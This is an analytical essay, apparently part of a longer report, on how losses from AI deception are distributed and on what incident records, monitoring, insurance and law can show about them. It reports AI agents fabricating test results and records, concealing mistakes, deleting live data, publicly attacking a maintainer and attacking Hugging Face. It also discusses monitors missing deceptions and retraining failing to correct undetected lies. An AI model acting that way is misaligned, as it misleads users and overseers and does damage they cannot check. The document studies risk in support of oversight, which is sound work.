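The stakes of AI deceptions are probably unequal too, at least for a company that provides a model to many customers. The total harm from its model's deceptions resembles the pooled losses of 89 banks, because it includes harm from lies to both students and hospitals. A single customer is more like a single bank, and its own losses could have a much thinner tail.

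Concealment is part of many frauds and data breaches, but heavy tails don't seem to require it. Nuclear incidents have a similar tail index, and an accident that wrecks a reactor is hard to hide. In Shevchenko and colleagues' data, the mean loss was 116 times the median for errors in processing orders and similar transactions, based on 44 cases, and 44 times the median for malicious breaches. These comparisons support premise 1 for AI failures in general, but they give no reason to think that deceptions have heavier tails than honest mistakes. The databases record the whole loss from each event and don't separate out how much concealment added.

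The claims that Henderson and colleagues grouped by cause are the closest parallel to a flaw in a shared model, but their index of 0.74 may not apply to the number of deceptive acts per flaw. A flaw in a model's weights is present in every copy from the start, while a cyberattack often has to reach its victims one at a time. The number of users who meet the circumstances that trigger the flaw might therefore follow a quite different distribution, limited by the size of the provider's customer base.

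The record for AI is also much shorter. Sornette and colleagues had only 99 nuclear incidents to work with from nearly 60 years. AI agents have been in wide use for only a few years, and they change from one release to the next. Wheatley and colleagues' index fell by a third in eight years, so even a good estimate may not stay accurate for long.

Late reports make the newest data especially unreliable. Advisen's yearly count of cyber events rose from 4,800 in 2008 to 16,800 in 2016, then appeared to fall in all the most affected sectors at once. Shevchenko and colleagues attribute the fall to reporting delays, with no sign that security had improved. For the same reason, recent years in a database of AI incidents could look safer than they were.

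## What the records of AI deception show

Several organisations keep lists of cases in which AI systems deceived or disobeyed people, and the longest have well over a thousand entries. Most entries describe minor harm and a few describe serious harm, as we would expect from premise 1. The organisations grade incidents by the strength of the evidence, by how hard the behaviour was to catch or by a severity rank, and rarely by money lost. The first three kinds of grade can't show how much of the total loss comes from the worst few incidents.

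### Incidents graded by evidence

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, started their search for the 698 incidents with about 3.4 million posts from the social network X, dated between October 2025 and March 2026. A language model kept 183,420 that might describe an AI system acting deceptively or against its user's wishes. A stronger model then scored each of these from 0 to 9, and the incidents are the cases that scored 5 or more.

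| Score | What it means | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, of minor behaviour or of doubtful credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that was limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of significant misalignment or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious behaviour, clearly strategic and clearly covert | 0 |

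The counts fall faster at each step, by factors of about 3, 5 and 29. The scores mostly rate how convincing the evidence is. If they measured losses instead, this pattern would suggest a thin tail. The model's instructions, which were to choose the lower score when in doubt and to keep 9 for cases that "should be extremely rare", could also produce the pattern on their own.

These scores are a poor measure of harm. The only incident that scored 8 was one in which an AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and every database deletion in the collection scored lower. The attack was unpleasant for the maintainer, but the agent made it openly, so it may not have been deceptive.

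The model also gave each post a separate score for harm. Shaffer Shane and colleagues treat all its scores as a guide to what to investigate first, not as an absolute measure of severity.

The scores for evidence are fairly reliable. On 52 test posts, the model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But the study can't be used to estimate a rate of deception, because nobody counted the interactions in which an AI system could have deceived its user and didn't. The 698 incidents are 0.4 percent of the posts that passed the first filter, and those posts passed it because they looked alarming.

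The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts passing the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. The Centre has since continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). June's count was therefore probably about half that of the month to 12 March, so the rise has not been steady. The newspaper Eastern Eye gives a total of more than 1,600 incidents for 2026 and says software developers posted most of them.

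OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes deception as worsening. An increase in the number of deceptions could give that impression even if the typical one were no more harmful than before.

### The costliest incidents may not be deceptions

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harm in the incidents they studied was minor or easy to reverse. The exceptions included an agent that destroyed a live system holding two and a half years of students' work and another that caused a 13-hour outage of Amazon's cloud infrastructure.

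The clearest dollar figure comes from a case in which an agent managing a cryptocurrency token's reserves sent a stranger 5.2 percent of all the tokens, worth about $270,000, when he had asked for a tiny fraction of that. The token's price then fell by 60 percent. If $270,000 was the value before the fall, all the tokens together were worth about $5.2 million and lost about $3.1 million on paper. The estimated harm from this one act is therefore about twelve times larger if it includes the other holders' losses.

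But it was probably not a deceptive act, since the stranger had manipulated the agent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also find their more severe cases hard to attribute to scheming. Misunderstood instructions or a failure to foresee the consequences could explain the deleted data and the outage equally well. Many of the most harmful entries may therefore be honest mistakes. A tail fitted to them would describe AI failures in general, and the tail for deception alone could be lighter or heavier.

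The clearest deceptions in the collection have no known monetary loss. Most often, the system claimed to have done something it hadn't. One AI system reported invented test results for a trading strategy, including win rates and profits. If the user had traded on those results, they could have lost any amount up to their savings. Because the system admitted the fabrication, the user may have lost nothing.

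Even the Replit case lacks a dollar figure. Trout and colleagues say the agent faked about 4,000 records, but that number measures the size of the deception, not what the delay and extra work cost Lemkin.

### Why severity ranks are not amounts

The AI Incident Tracker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rates each incident from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental harm. It gives three ratings for each kind, covering direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the assessor inferred from the description. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's 1,498 incidents as of June 2026.

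For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have the top rating of 5. It is tempting to read a tail index from such figures, but the answer depends on how much money each rating stands for. If the other 332 incidents with ratings other than 1 all have ratings of 2 or more, about 33 times as many incidents reach a rating of 2 as reach a rating of 5. For a power law, the index would then be

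α = ln 33.2/(3 × ln r)

where r is the ratio between the smallest losses at one rating and at the next. With r = 2, α is about 1.7. With r = 3 it is about 1.1, and with r = 10 it is about 0.5. The same 1,498 ratings are therefore compatible with a tail in which the worst 1% of acts cause a modest share of the harm, and with one that has an infinite mean.

Giudici and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating the ratings only as an order from less to more severe. They use versions of the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, to calculate how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five positive ratings. Environmental harm scores highest on their main index, at 0.461.

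The high value for environmental harm doesn't show whether the few incidents with high ratings did more harm than all the rest. By Giudici and colleagues' formula, the index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. The value for environmental harm is close to that because almost all the incidents have the same low rating for it, as one would expect when most AI incidents have nothing to do with the environment. Giudici and colleagues also caution that a high value doesn't indicate greater severity.

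The tracker is a poor sample of deceptions. Its largest category, with 567 incidents, covers malicious use of AI by people. Deception by the systems themselves would mostly fall under safety, failures and limitations, a category of 314 incidents that also includes crashes and ordinary errors.

### What evaluators and developers choose to publish

METR grades its 44 incidents on two scales. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Twenty-five incidents involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

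Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. A lie about a hobby project could therefore rank above a lie that cost a company $1 million, if the first was harder to discover. METR's grades are useful for judging whether companies could control their agents, but they would be a poor guide to losses, because the loss from a lie also depends on what people did while they believed it.

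The proportions in the catalogue can't be used as rates either. METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests, which had produced more than 100 successful attempts at cheating, and chose the ones it found most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from the reports Anthropic publishes with its new models. The last two came from companies that shared them anonymously. With this mix of sources, a developer that discloses more will appear to have worse models.

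In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for disclosing cases of misalignment, with six reports from the previous six months. The journalist Mike Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, says the reports include agents that made up data and agents that hid their mistakes. All six involved models still in development. Such cases can reveal a new kind of behaviour early, but they probably cause much less harm than the same behaviour would among paying customers.

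Outsiders have compiled longer lists. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 loss-of-control incidents. The two lists use different definitions and may cover different periods, so the gap between six and 80 shows how much a count depends on who compiles it, not that OpenAI concealed the rest.

### Fewer incidents per unit of use

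The best evidence of a trend is the estimate by Trout and colleagues that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent between 2023 and 2025. Their incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Their use index combines the numbers of users and messages, the amount of text processed, and companies' spending on AI models.

Over the two years, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the index of use grew 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell to about 20 percent of its starting value. Leaving out any one data series puts the final ratio between 11 and 31 percent of its starting value. Trout and colleagues also left out two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 variants.

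The decline may therefore be real, but deceptive acts can have contributed little to it. The companies' disclosures consist largely of banned accounts and reports of harmful content, which reflect what people did with AI. The index also mixes harm that occurred with harm that the companies prevented. Journalists may also lose interest in AI failures as these become routine, and report fewer of them. For this to explain the whole decline, the share of incidents reported would have to have fallen by about four fifths.

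Trout and colleagues also claim that the largest losses are growing, and they support this with examples from different years. A rise in the number of incidents would by itself produce some of that growth. If losses were independent draws from the same power law, 3.8 times as many incidents would make the typical worst loss 2.4 times as large at α = 1.5 and 6.7 times as large at α = 0.7.

The examples suggest a far larger increase. Even if Air Canada's chatbot had invented a $1,000 refund, the solar company's loss of tens of millions of dollars in contracts would be at least 10,000 times as large. So either the distribution changed or the examples are not comparable. The Air Canada case became famous because a court held the airline responsible for its chatbot, and it may not have been the most expensive AI failure of its time. The solar company's figure comes from its own lawsuit.

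Even if the number of incidents really fell, harm might not have fallen. If the rate of deception per unit of use dropped by 80 percent and the mean severity rose fivefold, the expected harm per unit of use would stay the same. With α close to 1, most of the rise in severity could come from acts too rare to appear in three years of data. Trout and colleagues say that their ratio doesn't show how losses are distributed.

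### What ten million clean sessions can rule out

A developer that monitors its own agents has a better record than any public list, because it knows how many sessions it has checked. Suppose it finds no severe deception in 10 million sessions. If sessions are independent, the earlier 3/n rule puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the next billion sessions would contain

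1,000,000,000 × 3/10,000,000 = 300

severe deceptions.

The figure of 300 is an upper limit, and a reasonable forecast would be lower. If the developer considered all rates equally plausible before it looked, it should now expect about 100 severe deceptions in the next billion sessions, with a 1% chance of none. A common alternative assumption, which gives more weight to low rates beforehand, lowers the expected number to about 50 and raises the chance of none to 10%.

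These calculations also assume that the monitor catches every severe deception. If it catches a share s of them, the limit on the rate becomes 3/(10,000,000 × s). For the next billion sessions, that limit is 600 severe deceptions if the monitor catches half of them, and 3,000 if it catches a tenth. The developer can measure s for deceptions it knows how to stage in a test, but a model may deceive in ways that nobody thought to test.

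Clean sessions are less reassuring when the possible deception is more harmful. If a severe deception costs $1 million, ten million clean sessions still allow an expected loss of up to 30 cents per session. That is 100 times the 0.3 cents of expected harm per interaction from all the deceptions in the running example. To bring the limit down to 0.3 cents, the developer would need a billion clean sessions, or a trillion if a severe deception costs $1 billion.

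The number of sessions a developer needs to limit the expected harm from a type of act grows in proportion to the loss each act causes. Under a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, acts that cause ten times the loss contribute about 79% as much to the expected harm, so the developer can't ignore them. But limiting their contribution to the same amount takes ten times as many sessions.

### Successful deceptions are missing

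People usually learn of a deception because it failed, which is a serious problem for any record of deceptions. A lie that nobody doubts leads to no complaint, post or lawsuit.

Even large developers can be slow to notice what their systems have done. In July 2026, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wheatley reports that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it several weeks later. Hugging Face had security staff and a reason to investigate, while a user who receives a false but plausible report may have neither.

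How much this matters depends on how harm grows while a deception stays hidden. Suppose a record covers the first 18 months of a system's use, and people discover deceptions after four months on average. About 1% of deceptions would stay hidden for more than 18 months, so the record could not include them. If harm doubles every three months, as in the earlier example of exponential growth, that 1% would cause about 71% of the expected harm. If harm grows in proportion to time, which fits the fraud data better, the same 1% would cause about 6%.

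In the first case, no loss in the record could be more than 64 times its starting size, because 18 months allows only six doublings. This would badly mislead anyone who analysed the data, because losses would seem to have a ceiling that was actually set by how long records had been kept.

Comparing two lists can give a rough idea of how many discovered deceptions are on neither. In an invented example, one list has 700 incidents, another has 100, and ten appear on both. The first list therefore includes a tenth of the incidents on the second. If it also includes a tenth of all incidents, there are about 7,000. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Striking incidents are more likely to be on both, which makes the estimate too low. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AI Incident Database, so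 the true number may be much larger than the number on either list. The method can't count deceptions that nobody has noticed.

The incidents that become public are also a biased sample. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that databases built on news reports over-represent stories that are novel, emotional or involve measurable harm such as a death. Posts on X over-represent behaviour dramatic enough to share, whether or not it did any harm. Developers inside companies may have found deceptions that caused large losses but can't discuss them because of confidentiality. News reports therefore make large losses look more common than they are, while confidentiality and undetected lies have the opposite effect. Nobody has measured these biases, so there is no way to correct for them.

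### Low risk because of limited abilities

Anthropic has claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In a review published in October 2026, METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

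METR's reason suggests that the worst possible loss depends on what the models can do. If so, a more capable successor would raise the ceiling on losses. In the earlier Pareto example with α = 0.8, raising the ceiling from $1 million to $1 billion roughly quadrupled the mean severity. Only one act in 10,000 would reach the old ceiling, so the two models' records would look almost the same.

Better models could also shift the whole distribution upwards. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold a year. Nobody has shown that the stakes rise at the same pace. But if every loss became eight times as large, the chance of a loss above any given high level would rise about 23-fold under a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and about 10-fold with α = 1.1. The tail index would stay the same, so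 an analyst who checked only the index would miss the increase.

Harm depends as much on what people allow agents to do as on what the agents are able to do. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute the mild harm in their records partly to agents still working mostly with code and data, where backups can undo the damage. The same tendency to deceive would do far more harm in an agent that moved money or ran a power grid. The researchers describe their findings as a snapshot of an early phase.

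Companies can't improve their estimates of the tail just by waiting for more data, as a home insurer might, because customers will probably have moved on to a new generation of models before the old one has caused 100 large losses. Ten million clean sessions with the old model are good evidence about the new one only if the old model had the ability and access to do serious harm but did none.

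## Lowering the rate or limiting the worst cases

A company can reduce the harm from its system's deceptions by making them rarer or by limiting the damage any one of them can do. Which approach reduces harm more depends strongly on the tail index.

### When only average behaviour matters

AI alignment researchers call a situation *low-stakes* if no small set of the system's decisions matters much. Only its average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts deceiving people in a new way in such a situation, its developer can notice, retrain it on those cases and accept the harm done in the meantime.

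Whether a situation qualifies depends on ρ, the most harm one decision can do, and k, the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. Their product, ρk, is the most harm the system could do before anyone corrects it. In the running example of a billion interactions a year, a delay of one month makes k about 83 million. Even if no interaction could do more than $100 of harm, ρk would be about $8 billion. A delay of one day would reduce it to about $270 million. These figures assume that every interaction goes as badly as possible, which is extremely unlikely if failures are independent but less so if all copies of the system share a flaw.

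The formal goal is for the system's total shortfall over T decisions, relative to a well-behaved system of similar ability, to be at most proportional to ρk√T. Quadrupling the number of decisions then doubles the permitted total and halves the permitted shortfall per decision. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simple learning problems, but not for neural networks.

A power law with no upper limit on harm doesn't meet the definition of low-stakes at any α, because the definition concerns the worst that could happen. An ordinary year still looks fairly low-stakes at α = 1.5, where the ten worst acts cause only about 8% of the harm, but not at α = 0.7.

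Critics of the idea point out that retraining corrects only what the developer can recognise. If the people who grade the system's answers believe a lie, training rewards it, and harm can build up through thousands of small decisions that nobody understands. Another objection is that the comparison may be too generous, because it measures the system against the best model that training could produce, when the company's real alternative might be a human employee who does better than either.

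A third worry is that assuming low stakes might favour training methods that themselves raise the stakes. Defenders reply that the assumption is about the setting in which people use the system, so it does not cover a method that creates new dangers. Some optimists consider the low-stakes problem largely solved. If they are right, the main remaining concern would be abrupt, irreversible acts.

### Halving the rate or capping each loss

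The table compares two ways to reduce the harm from the 10,000 deceptive acts in the running example. One halves the rate of both small and large deceptions, and the other caps each loss at $10,000. The distribution with α = 0.7 has a minimum loss of $10. It has no finite mean, so the table gives its typical yearly total and its expected total if no loss can exceed $1 billion.

| Measure | α = 1.5, expected harm | α = 0.7, typical year | α = 0.7 with a $1 billion ceiling, expected harm |
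|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $3.0 million | $23 million | $83 million |
| Half as many deceptions | $1.5 million | $8.4 million | $42 million |
| No loss above $10,000 | $2.8 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Both | $1.4 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

At α = 1.5, the cap affects only about ten acts a year and reduces expected harm by 7%. The company would have to cap losses at $178 to match the effect of halving the rate, and a system limited to so little damage would probably not be very useful. At α = 1.1, a cap of about $11,000 reduces expected harm as much as halving the rate does. At α = 0.7 with the $1 billion ceiling, even a cap of $100 million would match halving the rate.

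The rate therefore still matters when the tail is heavy. Halving it halves the expected harm for any distribution with a finite mean. When the mean is infinite, halving the rate cuts the typical total by more than half, because fewer deceptions also make an enormous loss less likely. Here, with a tail exponent of 0.7, the typical total falls by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7.

The main advantage of a cap is that the company doesn't need to know α. Expected harm differs by a factor of 28 between the first and last columns without a cap, but with one it is $2.8 million or $2.4 million. The company can also check a cap by looking at what the system can spend, delete or send, instead of waiting for rare losses.

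Even if the harm from each deceptive act is capped, the total over a year can be very large. If a shared flaw produces 500,000 deceptive acts, a limit of $10,000 on each still allows $5 billion of harm. The cap must also cover harm from what people do because they believe the system.

### Fewer deceptions, more harm

The calculation for a lower rate assumed that small and large deceptions became rarer together. Suppose instead that a new model never commits the 97% of acts that cost less than $1,000, perhaps because graders caught those lies during training. The new model is also more capable, so its users give it more access, and it commits 1,200 costlier acts a year instead of about 316. With α = 1.5, these average $3,000 each. The rate of deception has fallen by 88%, but the expected annual harm has risen by 20%, to $3.6 million.

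The average severity in this example rose tenfold, from $300 to $3,000. Removing only the small lies would also raise the average while reducing the total, so a higher average doesn't prove that things have got worse. Trout and colleagues describe something similar in anaesthesia. US insurers and anaesthetists began pooling confidential malpractice claims to work out safer practices. Patient deaths fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the mean payment per paid claim rose, but premiums fell substantially.

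### What insurers can pool

An insurer has to hold enough capital for a bad year. If losses are independent and none is too large, good luck on some policies mostly offsets bad luck on others, so a large pool needs less spare capital per policy. Trout and colleagues warn that this no longer holds when one loss can dwarf all the others. Each new policy then adds more exposure to a catastrophe than its premium can cover.

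Pal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age*, work out where this happens. They measure risk by *value at risk*, the loss that an insurer will exceed only with some small, stated probability. For independent losses from a *stable* distribution, in which averages keep the same shape as single values, pooling n equal losses multiplies the spread of the average by

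n^(1/α − 1)

Pooling 100 policies reduces the spread to a tenth for normally distributed losses (α = 2 in this formula) and to about a fifth at α = 1.5. At α = 1, pooling has no effect. At α = 0.7 it makes the spread seven times as large, and at α = 0.5 a hundred times. The same boundary applies to the average harm per interaction in a growing deployment, which rises with scale only if the mean is infinite.

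Policies usually have a payment limit, which makes the insurer's mean loss finite. Pooling must then work once the insurer has enough policies, but it may need a great many. In one simulation by Pal and colleagues with an index of 1, an insurer became worse off as it took on its first risks and better off only later. They found this pattern only for indices between about 0.8 and 1.12.

Their test on real data is less convincing. They fitted a power law to 9,015 data breaches and got an index of 0.19. With that index, the insurer's best choice was to cover nothing. But 0.19 is far below the 0.37 to 0.7 that other researchers estimated for large breaches, and fitting the curve slightly differently to the many small breaches could change it.

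Correlation can defeat pooling even when the tail is thin. If each policy's loss has a standard deviation of s and any two losses have a correlation of r, the average over n policies has a standard deviation of

s × √((1 − r)/n + r)

For 10,000 independent policies this is 1% of s. With a correlation of only 0.01 it is 10%, and adding more policies can't bring it below that. Pal and colleagues prove that the boundary at α = 1 still holds under some forms of dependence between losses, but the main form they study is weak and doesn't make extreme losses happen together, as a defect in a widely used AI model could.

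Insurers are responding with exclusions and limits. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by the failure of an upstream model provider until insurers can handle them. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above it. For comparison, they estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the United States about $150 billion in today's money. For larger losses, they suggest a mutual fund among AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government guarantees.

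An insurer's payment limit doesn't reduce harm by itself. It protects the insurer and leaves losses above the limit with the customer or the customer's victims. But it gives customers a reason to limit what their systems can do. Trout and colleagues also suggest basing premiums partly on how much a customer uses AI, which makes sense if expected harm grows in proportion to the number of interactions.

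### Legal thresholds and published rates

In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2023) argued that regulators had long paid little attention to extreme outcomes from AI. He said that the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, and the White House's AI Bill of Rights mainly addressed immediate risks such as bias. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, focuses instead on extreme outcomes.

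The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that these include helping to create weapons of mass destruction, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, and evading the control of its developer or user.

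Deception is not a separate item on that list, though a system might well use it to evade control. The law also requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and share their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). These frameworks will tend to focus on the same extreme harms.

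Researchers, by contrast, mostly publish average rates, such as Zhang's 2% for severe misreporting by coding agents. Readers can't tell from a rate how close a system is to the legal threshold. In the next table, the rate stays at 10,000 deceptive acts a year and only the tail changes. The bottom row uses an assumed cap of $100 billion per loss.

| Severity distribution | Average wait for an act costing over $1 billion | Share of expected harm from such acts |
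|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 3 million years | 0.03% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 21,000 years | 18% |
| Pareto, α = 0.7 | 40 years | 82% |

A law aimed at billion-dollar incidents covers most of the harm from deception if α is 0.7, but almost none of it if α is 1.5. The law also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so ten million separate lies costing $300 each would do $3 billion of harm without crossing the threshold, unless a court treated the flaw behind them as one incident.

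### Whether a tail can justify unlimited precaution

If expected harm is infinite, it can't guide action. Half of an infinite expected loss is still infinite, so halving the rate of deception would appear to achieve nothing, and any measure that made the expected loss finite would appear justified whatever its drawbacks. Economists have argued over a closely related problem in climate policy.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how an infinite value can arise without anyone assuming a power law. His argument concerns consumption, meaning everything people have to live on:

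1. Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, which is thin-tailed.
2. Nobody knows the spread of that distribution, so people must estimate it from a limited number of past observations. Allowing for the possibility that the true spread is larger gives the forecast a power-law tail.
3. The poorer people are, the more an extra dollar is worth to them. As the logarithm of consumption falls, this value rises exponentially.
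4. The probability of disaster falls only as a power of its size, so the rising value of a dollar outweighs it and the expected value is infinite.

Weitzman called this result the *dismal theorem* and described it as a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle". Society would give up everything it had in order to remove the risk.

He didn't think anyone should actually do this. He made the answer finite by assuming that consumption cannot fall below a certain floor, which he set according to how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. With his figures, the floor is 1% of current consumption if that amount is 100 times a year's consumption per person, and 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. An extra dollar is about 100 times as valuable at the lower floor as at the higher one, so the policy advice depends on how much people would pay, which nobody knows.

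The economist William Nordhaus concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many uncertain situations. Losing all consumption has to be infinitely bad, and the probability of losses has to fall slowly enough as they approach a total loss. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) illustrates a strange consequence of the first condition with an asteroid that would cost $10 trillion to deflect. People who considered zero consumption infinitely bad would pay this however small the chance of a collision, even if it were 10^(−1,000,000).

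If a loss is finite, there is a limit to what precaution against it is worth. If the end of civilisation counted as a loss of $10 quadrillion, removing a one-in-10-billion chance of it would be worth $1 million.

Nordhaus also separates two ways a tail can matter, using the example of how far from a fault line to allow buildings. Planners might consider the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the safe distance levels off as they consider rarer earthquakes, the tail matters but a best policy exists. If the distance keeps growing, no best policy exists, and only this case resembles the dismal theorem.

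To see which is more realistic, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries. The tail index was about 4.2 for all severe declines and about 2.4 for the very largest. He concluded that an index of 3 would trigger the theorem only if people's *risk aversion*, the power at which a dollar's value rises as consumption falls, were at least 4. But his formula requires the exponent of the probability density near zero, which is one less than the tail index he estimated. The correct threshold therefore equals the tail index, so it is 3 for an index of 3 and 2.4 for an index of 2.4. Weitzman uses a risk aversion of 2, so Nordhaus's conclusion holds, but by a much smaller margin than he suggests.

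Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepted that the amount people would really pay is finite, but replied that it still depends on exactly where an analyst cuts off the tail. He also argued that someone who finds the two sides equally credible should lean towards the heavy tail, because mistakes in that direction do less harm.

In the running example, suppose a company thinks α is equally likely to be 1.5, or 0.7 with a ceiling of $1 billion. The expected harm per act is $300 in the first case and about $8,300 in the second, so the average is about $4,300, nearly all of it from the heavier tail. Raising the ceiling to $100 billion increases the average to about $17,000. The company should therefore spend more on precautions than α = 1.5 alone would justify, but how much more depends on the ceiling. It can remove much of this problem by limiting what the system can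 do, which replaces the unknown ceiling with a real one.

Weitzman restricts the theorem to losses that could affect everything at once. If a risk threatens only a small part of what a person or society owns, the possible loss is limited. Most deceptions by AI systems are limited in this way. A coding agent with access to one company's files, for example, can't wipe out the world's wealth. But Weitzman includes "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible global catastrophes, and says that each might deserve its own rough estimate.

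The economists also disagreed about whether society could wait and correct its course later. Weitzman replied that a correction could come too late, because about 70% of the carbon dioxide people add to the air remains after ten years and 35% after a century. The low-stakes setting also depends on timely correction, since the developer has to notice the problem and retrain the model before it does much harm. A company can withdraw a faulty model far faster than anyone can remove carbon dioxide from the air, so waiting to learn is more defensible for most deceptions than for the climate. It is least defensible for deceptions that conceal the evidence or immediately do irreversible damage.

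### Small lies and lost trust

All these comparisons count only the direct loss from each deception. Someone could object that the main harm of frequent small lies is that people stop trusting the system, even when it tells the truth. On this view, the average rate matters more than the worst cases.

Kolt gives an early example of this kind of harm. In December 2022, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer forum for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT. No single wrong answer was a disaster, but users could post plausible answers faster than the site could check them, and its moderators judged that too few of them were correct. Most of the wrong answers were probably honest mistakes in the sense used here, but frequent deceptions could ruin a shared resource in the same way.

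In the running example, the direct harm from deception is 0.3 cents per interaction. If the lies lead people to spend one extra second checking each of the billion interactions, and their time is worth $36 an hour, the checking costs $10 million a year, more than three times the direct harm. Almost all of that cost falls on people whose interaction contained no deception. Companies may also adopt useful systems more slowly. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of concerns about errors and malfunctions.

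To include these harms, a measure of a deception's severity would have to count the victim's own loss, extra checking, abandoned uses and true statements that people no longer believe. It would leave out checking that honest mistakes make necessary anyway, and any loss of trust that only corrects overconfidence. Nobody has measured this. The harm from one more lie may also depend on how many came before it, since users might tolerate a low rate of lies but abandon the system if the rate rises. An analyst could then no longer treat severities as independent draws and add them up.

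Lost trust is not necessarily a reason to prioritise lowering the rate either, because one notorious case can damage trust more than thousands of minor ones. Trout and colleagues think a serious AI accident could set back adoption by a decade, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima did for nuclear power. If so, much of the harm from lost trust would come from the worst few acts.
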